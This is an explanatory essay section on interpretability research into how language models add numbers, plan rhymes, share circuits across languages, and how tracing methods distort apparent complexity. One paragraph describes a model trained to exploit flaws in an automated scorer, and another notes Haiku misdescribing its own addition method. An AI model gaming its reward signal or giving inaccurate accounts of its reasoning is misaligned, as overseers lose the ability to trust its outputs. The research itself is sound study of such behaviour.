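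Interventions supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path collapsed, but the estimate of the size stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 matched the account less well, since the model answered 91 and the same reasoning would predict 92.

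When asked how it got 95, Haiku incorrectly described its method as the textbook procedure of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

Some of the extra steps in Haiku's method are unavoidable. Suppose each number makes its own contribution to a unit's weighted sum, and let s(a, b) be the total for the problem a + b, minus the unit's threshold. Then

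s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the unit must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A unit therefore can't detect that a sum is 5 directly from the two numbers. The model needs an intermediate step, and Haiku's look-up features provide one.

Those features also work outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model had to predict the end time of a measurement in a table of astronomical observations, and when it predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the correct year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. A mechanism that seems elaborate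 for one sum may be efficient if the model uses its parts in many other places.

### Partial rules and rotating circles

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four models doing subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition. They first swapped activity between problems, as He and colleagues did with parity networks, to find the parts of each model that mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or 3,200 in total, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on each operation. About 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the others.

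Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but a combination can. If another rule favours answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both, and a third rule that favours answers below 165 would leave 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this general kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

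To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29%, from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Each problem relies on several rules, so losing one rarely makes every answer wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave slightly less support to the right answer.

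*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found what looks like a much more orderly mechanism. In the three models studied, each number from 0 to 99 has a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 10, six-tenths of a turn is added to nine-tenths. The total is one and a half turns, which ends at the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the total is 95 hundredths of a turn. Small transformers learn the same rotation method for modular addition, but here the periods suit decimal numbers.

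Nine numbers specify a position on the line and the four circles. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the internal representation of one number in a sum with a reconstruction from those nine values. At the best layer, the reconstruction was 86% as effective as the original activity at restoring the right answer. A reconstruction from nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method was 73% as effective. The advantage disappeared on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the circles do not fully explain how the model represents numbers.

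They also traced the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads copy the two numbers' representations to the end of the prompt, processing layers 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines two sets of positions into one. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small transformers, and note that a model could do this step in many ways.

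If the positions on the line were exact, adding them would be enough and the circles would be unnecessary. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles improve accuracy because the positions are noisy. They compare a model that uses only the line to a person adding with a slide rule instead of digits. If they are right, a mechanism with more parts persists because it makes fewer errors, as with the extra frequencies in modular addition.

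### Whether the accounts conflict

| Account | Models | Numbers | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues; Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model | 0 to 99 | Parallel paths for rough size and last digit |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Up to a limit that varies by model (1,000 in Llama 3 8B) | Many partial rules in separate neurons |
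| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | Rotations on circles, plus a line |

Two of the models appear in both of the last two rows, so differences between models can't fully explain the different accounts. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to describe, because the same neurons can be seen as a set of partial rules or as parts of a trigonometric calculation. Suppose a neuron's input follows a cosine wave that repeats every 10 and peaks at a height of 1 when the sum ends in 5. For sums ending in 4 or 6, the height is cos 36°, or 0.81. If the neuron's threshold is 0.9, it is active only when the sum ends in 5, which is one of the partial rules. A wave that repeats every 100 and peaks at a sum of 92 exceeds the same threshold for sums from 85 to 99, which gives a rough estimate of the sum's size.

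Ameisen and colleagues take roughly this view. They found features in Haiku that resemble the partial rules, and observed that these features carry out high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method. They also found that look-up features feed into rough sums, which feed into more exact ones, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics". But some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the circles.

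Researchers still disagree about whether one procedure accounts for most of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as part of a larger collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think the rotation method is central, though it may be one of several methods in use. Isolating the missing step in GPT-J would help settle this. The answer might still not apply to models that split numbers into separate digits, because they need further steps to put the digits together. Quirke and colleagues' small transformers, which read and wrote one digit at a time, did learn to carry.

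None of the three accounts describes the short method taught in schools. Training does not reliably produce the mechanism a person would find simplest, even for a task this easy. It also did not produce a table of 10,000 separate answers.

### Planning ahead and sharing across languages

The training objective scores one word at a time, but it can still produce mechanisms that prepare for later words. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", it wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to write a different line ending with "habit".

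The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit. In a test on 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because their replacement model lacked the right features or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

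Planning of this kind fits the argument that a simple objective can require a complicated mechanism. People who write couplets often choose a rhyme before they finish the line, so a model that works out the likely rhyme early can better predict the words leading up to it.

Other findings show that training can produce general mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, mostly the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, while separate features represented the language. The researchers could replace each part independently. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.

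Sharing circuits across languages can save a lot of space. With 50 languages and 100 such operations, a model would need 5,000 circuits if it had a separate one for every combination, but only about 150 parts if it handled the operation and the language separately. The sharing in Haiku is only partial, because the first and last layers are specific to each language and English has stronger connections to the output than other languages do.

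A model can also have both a general mechanism and a specialised one for the same job. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic scoring system, including a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The model had learned a general mechanism for producing responses that the system would score highly, which also led to behaviours it had not been trained to produce. When asked for the best ingredient in soup, however, most of the support for "chocolate" came from a separate mechanism that suggested chocolate in any recipe. The general mechanism also contributed, since suppressing it changed the answer to "vegetables".

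Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their published examples are therefore good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but poor evidence of how orderly a typical mechanism is.

### Larger models and longer training

A larger model could have more mechanisms, more general ones, or both. Several comparisons suggest that larger models have more general ones. When Lindsey and colleagues gave two models the same paragraphs in different languages, the active features overlapped more across languages in Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for pairs of languages with different alphabets. Ameisen and colleagues also report that Haiku's features often represent richer abstractions than those of their 18-layer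 model.

Larger models may also have additional mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs that larger ones look further ahead. But the arithmetic results suggest that extra size does not simply replace many rules with one. Nikankin and colleagues found partial rules in both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights. The 18-layer model and Haiku also share a basic structure for addition, although the patterns are clearer in Haiku.

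These comparisons can't show how the number of mechanisms grows with model size. Haiku and the 18-layer model differ in training as well as size, since only Haiku was fine-tuned, and the replacement models used to study them had different numbers of features. A proper test would train models of different sizes on the same data and count the units needed to explain the same share of each model's behaviour.

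To study the effect of longer training, Nikankin and colleagues compared saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. Partial rules were the main mechanism throughout, and the final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons whose rules survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what the rules contributed. The remaining rules were less important and later disappeared. The researchers found no sudden change from memorised answers to a single rule of the kind seen in small networks trained on modular addition. Because the comparison starts at step 23,000, it could have missed an earlier change.

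All of these models are old by the standards of October 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the newest, Anthropic's lightweight model Haiku, came out in October 2024. Newer models are much more capable and often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The studies mostly trace how a model produces a single token, so they provide little evidence about mechanisms that extend over thousands of tokens of written reasoning.

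### How tracing can hide complexity

The methods for tracing mechanisms partly determine how complicated those mechanisms look. One reason is that training the replacement model penalizes active features, so it leaves out any feature that improves the imitation by less than it adds to the penalty. That feature's contribution goes into the error nodes, which the researchers cannot interpret. In Haiku, even the largest replacement model left an error of about 22%. On one deliberately garbled request for harmful software, almost everything on the garbled words was error, so the graph could not explain why the model refused.

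Discarding weak influences simplifies the graph further. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, where the model had to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the important input to the graph's nodes comes from other nodes that remain in the graph and that researchers can interpret.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
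| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes account for about 0.021 each, while the last 99 add only about 0.0004 each. A short description therefore covers a good part of the computation, but improving on it takes many more nodes. The default setting keeps 55 nodes, less than a quarter of those in the largest graph.

Some omissions come from the design of the replacement model. Its features can send output to many layers at once, so it may show a long computation as a single step. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer showed seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another. In the usual version, all seven became features in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the more detailed version.

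Holding the attention patterns fixed can leave the most interesting part of a mechanism out of the graph. When Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed information moving from option B to the answer, but not how the model had identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found by hand that certain "correct answer" features influenced where the model attended. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the answer depends on something having switched a feature off.

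### How tracing can exaggerate complexity

A poor choice of units can make a mechanism look more complicated than it is. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the replacement model had divided the job among several more specific features. In larger replacement models, the features were even more specific. Someone who counted features would conclude that the mechanism had become more complicated, although the language model had not changed.

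The prompts about opposites show a similar problem. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the mechanism, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the researchers discarded weak influences. The mechanism therefore looks less general in the graphs than in the activity of the features.

Raw connections between features can also be misleading. Every feature in the replacement model has some connection to millions of others, and many strong connections join features that are never active together. These connections have no effect when the model processes real text, but they make the network look too tangled to understand. Restricting the analysis to features that are active on addition problems left a network whose connections mostly made sense.

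The replacement may also compute the same output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in their graphs and the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. They also disturbed the original model and the replacement in the same way, and the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over many layers. Because errors of both kinds occur, a graph may have more or fewer parts than the model does.

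### Whether short explanations exist

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in 2025 that systems of this kind may not have short mechanistic explanations. The storage measurements partly support this, because an explanation a few pages long could not reproduce billions of bits of arbitrary content. But much of a model's capacity may go to storing facts, which need not make the mechanism complicated, just as adding names to a telephone directory doesn't complicate the instructions for using it.

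Interpretability research partly supports the argument. Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses their most consistent finding. They think only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the mechanisms faithfully. They still defend simplified accounts as a way to discover intermediate steps and check for hidden reasoning, but warn that their method could easily miss something important for safety.

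Ameisen and colleagues are more hopeful that better methods will shorten the descriptions. They think researchers need features at several levels of generality, so that someone could study "words that come before a date" without sorting through dozens of special cases. They eventually want a description whose units and connections hold for every prompt, which they say their current graphs do not provide.

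Failing to find a short explanation is weak evidence that none exists. Measuring Kolmogorov complexity involves the same difficulty, since no general procedure can establish that an object has no shorter description. Multiplication in small networks looked disorderly until researchers chose frequencies that suited it. In GPT-J, nine numbers summarise much of what thousands of neurons do during addition, though the summary leaves out the step that combines the two numbers being added.

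Even if each behaviour has a short explanation, the whole model may not. If a model had a million behaviours that each took 1,000 bits to explain and shared no parts, the full explanation would take a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Shared parts, like the look-up features for addition, would reduce that total, but the existing studies cover too few behaviours to estimate by how much.
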